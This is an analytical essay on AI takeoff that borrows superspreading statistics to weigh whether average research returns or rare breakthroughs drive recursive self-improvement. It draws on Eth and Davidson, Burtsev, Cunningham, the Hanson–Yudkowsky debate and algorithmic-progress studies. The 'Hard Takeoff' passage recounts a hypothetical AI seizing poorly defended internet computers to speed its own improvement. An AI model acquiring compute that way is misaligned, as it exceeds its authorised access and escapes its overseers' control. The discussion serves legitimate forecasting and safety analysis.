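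Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, searched the scientific literature for single cases that infected more than six people. They found 45 for the COVID-19 virus and 15 for the related SARS virus. The largest burst was 187 infections in a Hong Kong apartment block. Three standard extreme-value methods all gave an α between 1 and 2, which implies a finite average and an infinite variance. The result held when they multiplied the sizes by random errors of up to 50% and when they removed up to ten events.

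Data on clusters appear to support them. If cluster sizes follow a power law, plotting the logarithm of each cluster's rank against the logarithm of its size gives a straight line with a slope of −α. For COVID-19 clusters of more than 40 cases reported worldwide by June 2020, the points lie close to a line with a slope of about −1. The negative binomial fits the largest bursts especially poorly. When fitted to SARS contact-tracing data, it gives any one case about a one-in-a-billion chance of infecting 185 people, yet a burst of about that size happened in an epidemic of roughly 8,000 cases.

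Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete Generalised Pareto distributions*, objected that Wong and Collins had combined two different diseases. The two largest bursts in the combined sample were both SARS, and a statistical test suggested that the SARS and SARS-CoV-2 bursts came from different distributions (p = 0.015). Standard methods also assume that sizes can take any value, but infections come in whole numbers and a large sample contains thousands of tied values, so Daouia and colleagues used a method designed for whole numbers.

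They applied it to 88,527 cases from the contact-tracing programme in two Indian states that gave a k of 0.51. About 71% of these cases infected nobody, and the most infectious one infected 39 people. The estimated α was about 4.2, so the tail is fat but the variance is finite. Data on 33,903 South Korean cases from the summer of 2021, mostly Delta, gave an α of about 4.8. In South Korean data from early 2020, the tail might not be fat at all. For SARS alone they still found signs of an infinite variance, but they had only 15 events.

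For SARS-CoV-2, Daouia and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because their samples are hundreds of times larger and include everyone traced, not only published cases. But both countries were trying to prevent large bursts. India's strict lockdown in 2020 would have cut off the top of the distribution, and tracers may have lost track of the biggest gatherings. A maximum of 39 infections in 88,527 cases is low for a virus that infected about 50 members of a single choir in Washington State.

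The cluster data are harder to interpret. Daouia and colleagues found fat tails in cluster sizes for 13 of 15 countries and US states. In Colorado, which had 4,769 clusters, α was about 1.9, on the border of infinite variance. But they counted everyone infected in a cluster, often across several generations. When R is close to 1, the total sizes of transmission chains follow a power law over a wide range, even if the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. A fat tail in cluster sizes therefore doesn't show that the number infected by each case has one.

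Some distributions have heavier tails than the negative binomial but lighter tails than a power law. Kremer and colleagues replaced the gamma distribution of expected infections with a lognormal one, which has a heavier tail but a finite variance, and it fitted the Hong Kong and Indian data better. Faddy and Pettitt examined clusters in ten kinds of setting and found longer tails than the negative binomial allows in large shared accommodation, meals and workplaces. So the negative binomial probably understates the largest bursts of COVID-19, but the variance is probably still finite.

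### When chance averages out

The answer to this dispute determines how much a large epidemic depends on single events. Suppose R is 2 and k is 0.1. Ten cases are then expected to cause 20 new ones, with a standard deviation of about 20. With 1,000 cases the standard deviation is about 10% of the expected number, and with 100,000 it is about 1%. Exceptional cases still cause most of the infections, but there are so many of them that their number varies little in percentage terms. From then on growth is predictable from R, and k has little effect.

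This relies on a finite variance, which makes the relative error shrink with the square root of the number of cases. Halving the error then takes four times as many cases. With an infinite variance and an α between 1 and 2, it takes more:

| Tail exponent α | Increase in cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Above 2 (finite variance) | 4 times |
| 1.7 | 5.4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times |
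| 1.1 | 2,048 times |

The central estimate from Wong and Collins's pooled data corresponds to an α of about 1.7. At that value, chance variation averages out almost as quickly as it does with a finite variance. Averaging becomes much slower only when α is close to 1.

The reason is the size of the largest burst. In the negative binomial example, the most infectious of 1,000 cases typically infects about 70 people, and the most infectious of a million infects about 190, a negligible share of the two million expected new infections. If R is still 2, but three-quarters of cases infect nobody and the rest follow a power law with an α of 1.1, the largest burst is about 110 infections among 1,000 cases and nearly 60,000 among a million, which is still about 3% of the expected total.

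Simulations of an epidemic with an R of 2.5 in a population of a million show how much the offspring distribution matters. They start with 1,000 people infected, far more than an outbreak needs to avoid dying out early. If offspring follow a negative binomial distribution with a k of 0.16, about 27% of the population is infected at the peak in nearly every run. If they follow a power law with an α of 1.1, the average peak is 19%, but a tenth of runs peak below 10% and another tenth above 34%. The timing also varies widely, because it depends on when the largest bursts happen. With an α of 2, the runs are about as predictable as the negative binomial ones.

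Averaging cancels only the luck that affects cases separately, so a larger epidemic is no less sensitive to a lockdown or a new variant.

A fat tail also makes R hard to measure. Suppose one case in a thousand infects 1,000 people and all the others infect nobody. R is 1, but a contact tracer who follows ten cases has a 99% chance of estimating it as zero, and will otherwise almost certainly estimate it as 100. For the same reason, an estimate of the average return to research could be too low if it is based on years without a breakthrough. Larger samples help only slowly. If α is close to 1, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true average only 20% to 40% of the time, even in samples of thousands.

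## The case that the average return decides

People who think the average return to research decides whether takeoff happens can accept that famous breakthroughs occur. They regard each one as one of thousands of contributions that the average already includes.

### Doublings per doubling

Eth and Davidson start from the moment when AI systems can do every task in AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed, so all further progress has to come from software, which they define as everything except hardware, including architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the last.

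Their toy example has one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and every paper is an equal step forward. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers finish in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress fizzles.

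If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over one month, and so on. They add up to 8 months, by which time the software has, in theory, doubled infinitely many times. The dividing line is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles and the wait stays the same.

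Eth and Davidson express this as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. If each software doubling takes m times as much research as the last, r is 1/log₂(m). The value of r is 0.63 in the example that fizzles, 1.71 in the one that explodes, and 1 at the threshold.

The value of r greatly affects how fast software improves. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, but progress is slowing. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

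Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth can become infinite by a finite date, as in the 8-month example, only if the generation time (how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop) shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building a new system always takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

### Estimating r

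The same number applies to human research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from history. If the efficiency of a type of software doubled four times while cumulative research on it doubled twice, r was 2. The most relevant data come from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field.

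| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson themselves call its assumptions questionable.

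They then adjust for what efficiency data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by a similar factor. This puts their best guess for r between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. For the case where the chips are fixed, their guess falls to between 0.5 and 2.

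The estimates range from well below the threshold to well above it, so they can't settle whether takeoff would follow. Eth and Davidson think it reasonably likely, but they say the period of growth would eventually end, because r must fall to zero as software nears its physical limits. The method does allow forecasts without predictions of individual discoveries. The estimate of 1.4 already includes the effect of any breakthroughs in image recognition between 2012 and 2022. As long as the next decade brings a similar mix of large and small advances, forecasters don't need to know which ones they will be.

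### Gains that get lost on the way

The threshold at an r of 1 applies when AI does all the research and every gain feeds straight back into it. In practice, people still do much of the work, and some of what AI systems contribute never reaches the next system. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number allows for both:

R_AI = χa/σ

For a small step in AI capability, *a* is the boost to research, χ (chi) is the share of that boost that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes. Code that fails evaluation, experiments that nobody can run safely, and ideas that wait months for a human reviewer all lower χ.

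Suppose a step could make research 3% more productive, 88% of that gain reaches the next system, and the step also makes further progress 2.5% harder. Then R_AI is 0.88 × 3 / 2.5, or about 1.06, so the gain slightly more than replaces itself. Hiring more researchers doesn't change R_AI in this model, because it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty by the same factor.

Those numbers come from one point in the second of Burtsev's four scenarios, the one in which AI reaches human-like general ability after about 13 years. He measures capability on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research paradigm), with human-like general ability at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The potential boost a stays at 3 throughout, while χ rises and progress gets harder:

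| Capability | χ | σ | R_AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (human-like general ability) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

R_AI is above 1 only between capabilities of about 0.11 and 0.30, and never by much. Even so, superintelligence arrives after about 25 years, compared with 96 without feedback. Part of that gain comes from feedback while R_AI is below 1. In the scenario with the weakest feedback, where a is 0.5 and R_AI never comes close to 1, superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

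The four scenarios differ only in a. When a is 0.5, 3, 6 and 15, the time between human-like ability and superintelligence is 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and less than six months, respectively. Changing one smooth quantity is therefore enough to produce anything from gradual progress to a sudden takeoff, without a breakthrough in any of the runs. But Burtsev had no direct measurements of a, of how quickly χ rises or of how quickly progress becomes harder, so the scenarios show what different averages could do without establishing the actual average.

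He also shows that the average has to cover the whole research field. Suppose two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7 on their own, and each gain at one also leads to 0.4 of a comparable gain at the other through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. Each gain then leads to 1.1 further gains in total, so the two laboratories together are above the threshold although neither is alone. In one of his simulations, three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years to go from human-like ability to superintelligence, while three closely connected actors take 2.8 years with 20% less research effort.

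### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the average return. They separate two effects of better algorithms on the search for further ones. Better algorithms can directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, so those systems do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects of a 1% improvement add up to more than 1%. If the direct effect is 0.4%, for instance, the effect through AI research has to be above 0.6%. In established industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1%.

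Neither effect is easy to observe, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that a company could in principle measure:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per gain in AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first factor is essentially Eth and Davidson's r. In their fully automated case, the other two factors multiply to 1, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Today's systems do only part of the research, so those two factors need separate estimates.

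Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and experimental computing power of the leading laboratories. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, since that is enough to produce the next point.

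They then estimate how much more productive it has become. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, partly because labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

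How far 9% falls short depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, the required gain would be about 8.5% per point, and the reported 9% would just meet it. A return that high is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress across all AI software, which would imply a return of about 2.1 if research effort has tripled.

However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than these figures suggest and the bar is higher. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore plausible but uncertain, and it describes an average over a period when the feedback was getting stronger.

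AI self-improvement might also cross the threshold only temporarily. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would no more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends when the part AI can't improve uses most of the computing power.

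### Why averaging might be justified

These models depend on the assumption that an average describes research well. The economist Robin Hanson defends it by arguing that most of the value of innovation in nearly every field has come from many small improvements, and that computer science and AI have so far followed the same pattern. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but argues that anyone who expects AI to be one needs evidence that it differs from other fields. Researchers' confidence that their own project will be the major breakthrough is weak evidence, because people in every field feel that way.

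The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from how people look for ideas. Valuable things usually take a lot of work to make, and fields with larger rewards attract more people. In a large, well-funded field, thousands of capable people have already looked for ideas that take little work and have huge effects, so few should be left. A small group can still make a big advance in a neglected field. Christiano thinks the Wright brothers were able to do this because aviation was a tiny industry and the first aeroplanes were worth little commercially. AI research was perhaps once neglected too, but it now receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

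Christiano's argument is strongest for improvements whose value is obvious as soon as someone finds them. It applies less to ideas that look useless until several other advances have been made, because investors have little reason to search for those ideas.

If Hanson and Christiano are right, the smooth curves in the models follow from simple statistics. A better algorithm usually multiplies efficiency, so the logarithms of the gains add up. Suppose efficiency triples in an average year, and that the total comes from a number of independent advances, each with a standard deviation as large as its mean. As with cases in a large epidemic, the variation in the total, relative to its size, then shrinks with the square root of their number:

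| Independent advances in the year | Standard deviation of the year's progress | Efficiency gain within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.7-fold to 5.2-fold |
| 25 | 20% | 2.4-fold to 3.7-fold |
| 400 | 5% | 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold |

With 400 advances, it hardly matters whether any one of them fails. The results would form a nearly straight line if plotted by year on a logarithmic scale.

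The cancellation depends on how evenly progress is spread across the advances. If one of the 400 contributes 30% of the year's expected progress, the standard deviation is about 30%, as if there were only 11 equal advances. It also depends on the advances being independent, because a new kind of chip or a shortage of data can change the value of every advance in the same year, just as a lockdown affects every case.

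Having many independent advances also makes it less likely that every chain dies out. If R is 1.1 and k is 0.1, a single case starts a lasting outbreak only 1.7% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 400 independent advances starts a lasting chain is about 99.9%. So if R is above 1, research could be as uneven as the spread of COVID-19 and still be almost certain to take off. Ord notes that a little randomness in the growth rate usually doesn't change whether growth accelerates, unless it stops growth altogether.

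### What would count against it

If the average return decides, measures of AI progress should mostly follow smooth trends, with jumps that are small compared with a year's normal progress. The gain in research productivity per point of capability should rise gradually towards the takeoff threshold, for example from 9% to 12% to 15%, so laboratories that measured it would have some warning. No laboratory should get years ahead of its rivals through one idea. If a well-known advance had never happened, progress would have been slower for a while, but other work would have made up most of the difference.

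Several findings would count against the view. The clearest would be a single advance that raised efficiency or capability as much as several years of ordinary work do, especially if it didn't need a matching increase in computing power. Another would be an estimate of r that drops from above 1 to below 1 when one discovery is left out of the data. A long stall in progress despite growing research effort, ended suddenly by one new idea, would be similar evidence.

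In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games and soon beat the programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI progress comes in large lumps. Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution of gains, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence of how common large earthquakes are. Two large gains in a row would have been stronger evidence.

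Hanson also proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for another surprise. The inequality of citations between papers is very similar across scientific fields, so if machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few big ideas, its citations should be unusually concentrated. But citations may reflect only which paper was the best of its year, not how much better it was. If so, they could look the same whether a field advanced in small steps or large ones. Direct data on the sizes of advances would be better evidence.

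None of these models contains a distribution of advance sizes, so they can't show whether progress comes from many typical advances or a few exceptional ones. Eth and Davidson give every paper in their toy example the same value. Cunningham and colleagues work with smooth quantities, as does Burtsev, who discusses sudden discoveries only in a brief extension. An r of 1.4 could come from a thousand papers of similar value, or from ten that mattered and 990 that didn't.

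Someone who thinks the average decides can answer that this doesn't change the threshold. Suppose that, in the explosive version of the toy example, ordinary papers achieve nothing and breakthroughs that each double efficiency arrive at random, with the same average waits as before (2 months, 1.5 months and so on). The explosion still comes after 8 months on average, but its date now varies, with a standard deviation of about 3 months. In the fizzling version, the waits still get longer on average, so progress still fizzles.

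That answer assumes the average is known. If the estimate of 1.4 for r came from a thousand independent advances of similar size, random variation in the number of advances would give it a standard error of about 0.04, and the estimate would be safely above 1. If it came from ten, the standard error would be about 0.44, and the true value could easily be below 1. The random version of the toy example also assumes that breakthroughs keep arriving at the rate the average implies, no matter how hard the next one is to find.

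## The case that a few insights decide

An average from past research describes future research only if the two work alike. People who think a few insights decide whether takeoff happens expect them to differ. The best known of these people is Yudkowsky, who debated the question with Hanson on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.

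### What an insight does to later research

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways one improvement leads to others. In a cascade, one change makes a different one possible. Farming, for example, led to regular trade, then records of debts, then writing. In a cycle, the same step repeats, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did.

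Insights often lead to other insights, but repeating Newton's work wouldn't produce a calculus twice as powerful. Improvements to an AI system would also have to be new each time, so Yudkowsky didn't expect self-improvement to grow as smoothly as the number of neutrons in a reactor. He still thought it made sense to ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

He expected most self-improvement to fail. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, can translate itself to run faster. But it still produces the same translations, so translating itself again gains nothing. In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, he wrote that most AIs wouldn't accelerate, and that a loop can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded.

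In an epidemic, the closer parallel to an insight of this kind would be a mutation that makes the virus more contagious, rather than a superspreader. The people a superspreader infects have the same R as everyone else, whereas a mutation raises R for every case that descends from the mutant. The dispersion parameter k doesn't capture this kind of change.

The strongest version of the argument assumes that advances are very unequal and that a few of them raise the yield of all the research that builds on them. Until one of these arrives, researchers can only measure how productive research is without it. Suppose that 10,000 past advances led directly to 8,000 others. R would be 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.01 if the variation were purely random, and takeoff would look impossible. If an insight then made every later advance 50% more fruitful, R would rise to 1.2. More data from before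 the insight would have made the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not have helped predict the rise.

If one team keeps the insight secret, R rises only for that team. This is why Yudkowsky thought a single project might outrun the rest of the world.

Finding the insight still depends on ordinary research. Suppose people start 400 chains of advances a year, R is 0.8, and one advance in 10,000 is an insight that pushes R above 1. The average chain has five advances, so there are 2,000 advances a year and about an 18% chance of finding the insight each year. If ordinary improvements raise R to 0.95, the average chain has 20 advances and the chance rises to about 55%.

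### A threshold without a deep insight

Yudkowsky's position in 2008 relied less on deep insights than this argument does. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the default case as an AI built by researchers with "shallow insights". It improves itself haphazardly until it is smart enough to do so reliably. He thought researchers would need deep insight to build an AI that kept its values through a billion changes to itself. He also allowed for a takeoff that lasted two years. When Hanson questioned this in the comments, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for that long would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

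He also described a way to cross the threshold without a new idea. In *Hard Takeoff*, from the same debate, he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already had in mind. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, but that would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on all the new machines, which would make it more likely to lead to others.

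The Chicago pile crossed its threshold in a similar way. Fermi had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and there was nothing special about the 57th. An ordinary addition can start a chain reaction if earlier ones have brought the system close enough. So a sudden takeoff would not be evidence that a breakthrough came just before it.

Readers of the 2008 post pointed out that Fermi had a precise model of neutrons, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate where the threshold was. He hoped only to determine whether returns on improved intelligence were far below the threshold, slightly above it or far above it.

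If returns are far below the threshold, self-improvement soon stalls. Suppose an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it invests. A thousand units of work then yield a gain of 6.908 units, and reinvesting that gain raises the total only to 6.915. If returns are slightly above the threshold, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If they are far above it, one system improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

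Yudkowsky thought the middle case unlikely. Growth stays steady only if returns diminish at exactly the right rate, so he expected self-improvement either to peter out rapidly or to explode. This is true in the long run, but growth can look fairly steady for a long time when returns are close to the threshold, which is 1 for Eth and Davidson's r. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The eleventh doubling then takes 65 days if r is 0.9 and 16 days if r is 1.1. In both cases, software is already about a thousand times as efficient as at the start when that doubling begins.

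### The missing ingredient

Yudkowsky gave new ideas a larger role in his 2021 debate with Christiano, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed, and that the Hiroshima bomb wasn't a larger version of an earlier bomb. He expected transformative AI to come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

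His main evidence was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Language, mathematics and spacecraft followed only the second increase.

Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a few simple changes could have unlocked a lot of unused potential. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years before hiring a sales department. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should already have found any simple change that made their products ten times better. Christiano also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he put the probability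 of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Alexander found Christiano's reply about evolution convincing. Yudkowsky himself had called the human example only a light suggestion in 2008, because five million years leave time for many improvements, each leading to the next. But Christiano's reply, like his argument about well-funded fields, is weaker for an ingredient that is useless until it is complete.

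The case for such an ingredient would be stronger if intelligence were simple. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, describes the argument that people might discover a simple technology in one or a few steps, and that if it is also very valuable, each step would be a huge advance. The group finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet sudden jumps in technology have been rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

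Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI had needed even less complexity than he expected, and that simple systems had improved surprisingly fast with more computing power. He could now imagine AI reaching somewhat beyond human level without recursive self-improvement. This supports his view that intelligence is simple, but it weakens the case that an idea is still missing, since existing ideas achieved more than he expected.

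Steady progress can also have abrupt effects without the discovery of a missing idea. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 at the same rate transforms society.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In 2008 Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017) that DeepMind's program contradicted this.

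AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without centuries of human knowledge about Go, after three days of playing against itself on four of Google's specialised chips. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without AI improving itself. Yudkowsky concluded that AI could make fast gains without the feedback loop on which he had based most of his argument.

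Some of the progress was less surprising than he remembered. He recalled skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo, the earlier version, a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but two public forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65%.

The strength of Hanson's reply, the comparison with a single large earthquake, depends on how many other advances we consider alongside AlphaGo Zero. Suppose jumps of its size make up one advance in 1,000 if progress is fairly even, and one in 50 if it is very uneven. Among 100 advances chosen beforehand, the chance of seeing at least one such jump is about 10% if progress is even and 87% if it is uneven. Seeing one would then raise the odds of the uneven view over the even one about ninefold.

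But people noticed AlphaGo Zero because it was exceptional. Among 5,000 advances, we would expect about five jumps of its size if progress is even and about 100 if it is uneven, so finding only one would favour the even view. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson made such a count. AI Impacts says that one jump among many areas of research would do little to raise its expectations, and that it would need to know whether people had already been trying to improve the same measure.

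Hanson's earthquake example also gives him less support than he needs, because a stable distribution can still be extremely uneven. Earthquakes one unit higher in magnitude are about ten times rarer, but each releases about 32 times as much energy, so the largest few release most of the total. His belief that progress is mostly small steps rests on the record of innovation in other fields, but he accepts in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation by a small, secretive team can sometimes matter a lot.

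The reply doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge. One example is enough to show that a program can do without it, at least in some domains. Go is an easy domain because its rules are fixed and a program can play any number of games against itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system. Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He expected an AI that could do most jobs to need a complicated combination of many tools.

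For takeoff, the number of further advances that AlphaGo Zero made possible matters more than how well it played, because a program can be far better than its predecessors and still lead to little else. Neither side estimated that number.

### Three separate claims

Arguments for the importance of breakthroughs often run together three claims: that breakthroughs supply most progress, that takeoff needs them, and that one would be enough. Each can be true without the others. Suppose that one advance in every 100 is a breakthrough:

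| | Breakthroughs supply most progress | Takeoff needs breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of each ordinary advance | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Offspring of each breakthrough | 180 | 12 |
| Share of offspring from breakthroughs | 60% | 11% |
| R for all advances | 2.99 | 1.06 |
| R for ordinary advances alone | 1.2 | 0.95 |

In the left-hand column, takeoff would be possible but slower without breakthroughs. In the right-hand column, breakthroughs contribute only about a ninth of the offspring, but R is below 1 without them.

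One breakthrough would not be enough in the right-hand column either. It would lead to 12 further advances, but if all later advances were ordinary, the burst would eventually fade, so takeoff there depends on breakthroughs continuing to arrive. A single breakthrough would be enough only if it permanently raised the yield of later advances, as a mutation does for a virus. Any such increase might be temporary, though, because in Burtsev's model R falls again as the new room for progress runs out.

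In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a threshold was likely but that AI might cross it with shallow insights or extra computing power. In 2021 he put more weight on a missing idea. Neither position requires that breakthroughs supplied most of the progress so far.

### How many breakthroughs remain

Several prominent researchers said in 2025 that AI still lacked something important. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said repeatedly that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in September 2025 that large language models were a poor starting point because they learn from text and not from the results of their own actions. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling.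 He doubted that much more computing power alone would transform models' abilities.

These statements are about human-level or more general AI, and none directly concerns takeoff. AI might start improving AI research in a loop before it matches people at everything, or fail to do so afterwards. The statements also predate the models of 2026, and all three men work on the kinds of research they say the field needs. The statements are best read as informed support for the claim that important ideas are missing, but weak evidence about how many.

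The number of missing ideas also means little unless we know whether takeoff needs all of them or only some. Suppose there are two, and researchers have an independent 50% chance of finding each within ten years. The chance that takeoff becomes possible in that time is 25% if it needs both ideas and 75% if either is enough.

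## How unequal are advances in AI research?

We can only guess how many breakthroughs AI still needs, but researchers have begun to measure how unequal past advances were. Two recent studies appear to reach opposite conclusions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace 88% of the efficiency gains they can explain to two advances. In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified 77 improvements to one small training task. Its figures imply that about 89% of the gain came from ideas of shallow or moderate depth.

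Both percentages are shares of a logarithm, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one.

### Two large shifts

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible for the reduction.

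The first experiments were ablations, which swapped one part at a time of a modern language model with 3.6 million parameters for an older or rival version and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. The largest effect came from normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Doing it before each layer's main calculation instead of afterwards reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

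These savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate a model from 2017, the loss predicted from the separate gains was 3.55×, but the measured loss was 1.33×. Over the whole path from the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the combined gain was 7.9×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T did, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes by itself.

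Even with generous allowances for parts that couldn't be tested, such as better data, the small-scale total is about 76×. The Epoch estimate is roughly 290 times as large.

The missing factor could come from advances that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Each model's error falls towards a floor as computation C increases. The error above the floor shrank as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for a 2017-type transformer. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match a transformer trained with computation C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

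The second large shift corrected a mistaken rule for dividing extra computation between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers published the rule, known as Kaplan scaling, in 2020. With ten times the computation, it recommends a model about 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found a better balance, a model about 2.8 times larger and 3.5 times the data. The old rule wastes little computation at modest scale, but the waste grows as scale increases.

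At 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the reconstruction comes to 3,360×:

| Change | Gain | Share of the gain in logarithms | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% | Extrapolated from small training runs |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% | Calculated from published formulas |
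| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each word) | about 2× | 9% | Earlier studies |
| Four later changes to the transformer | 1.33× | 4% | Measured in small training runs |

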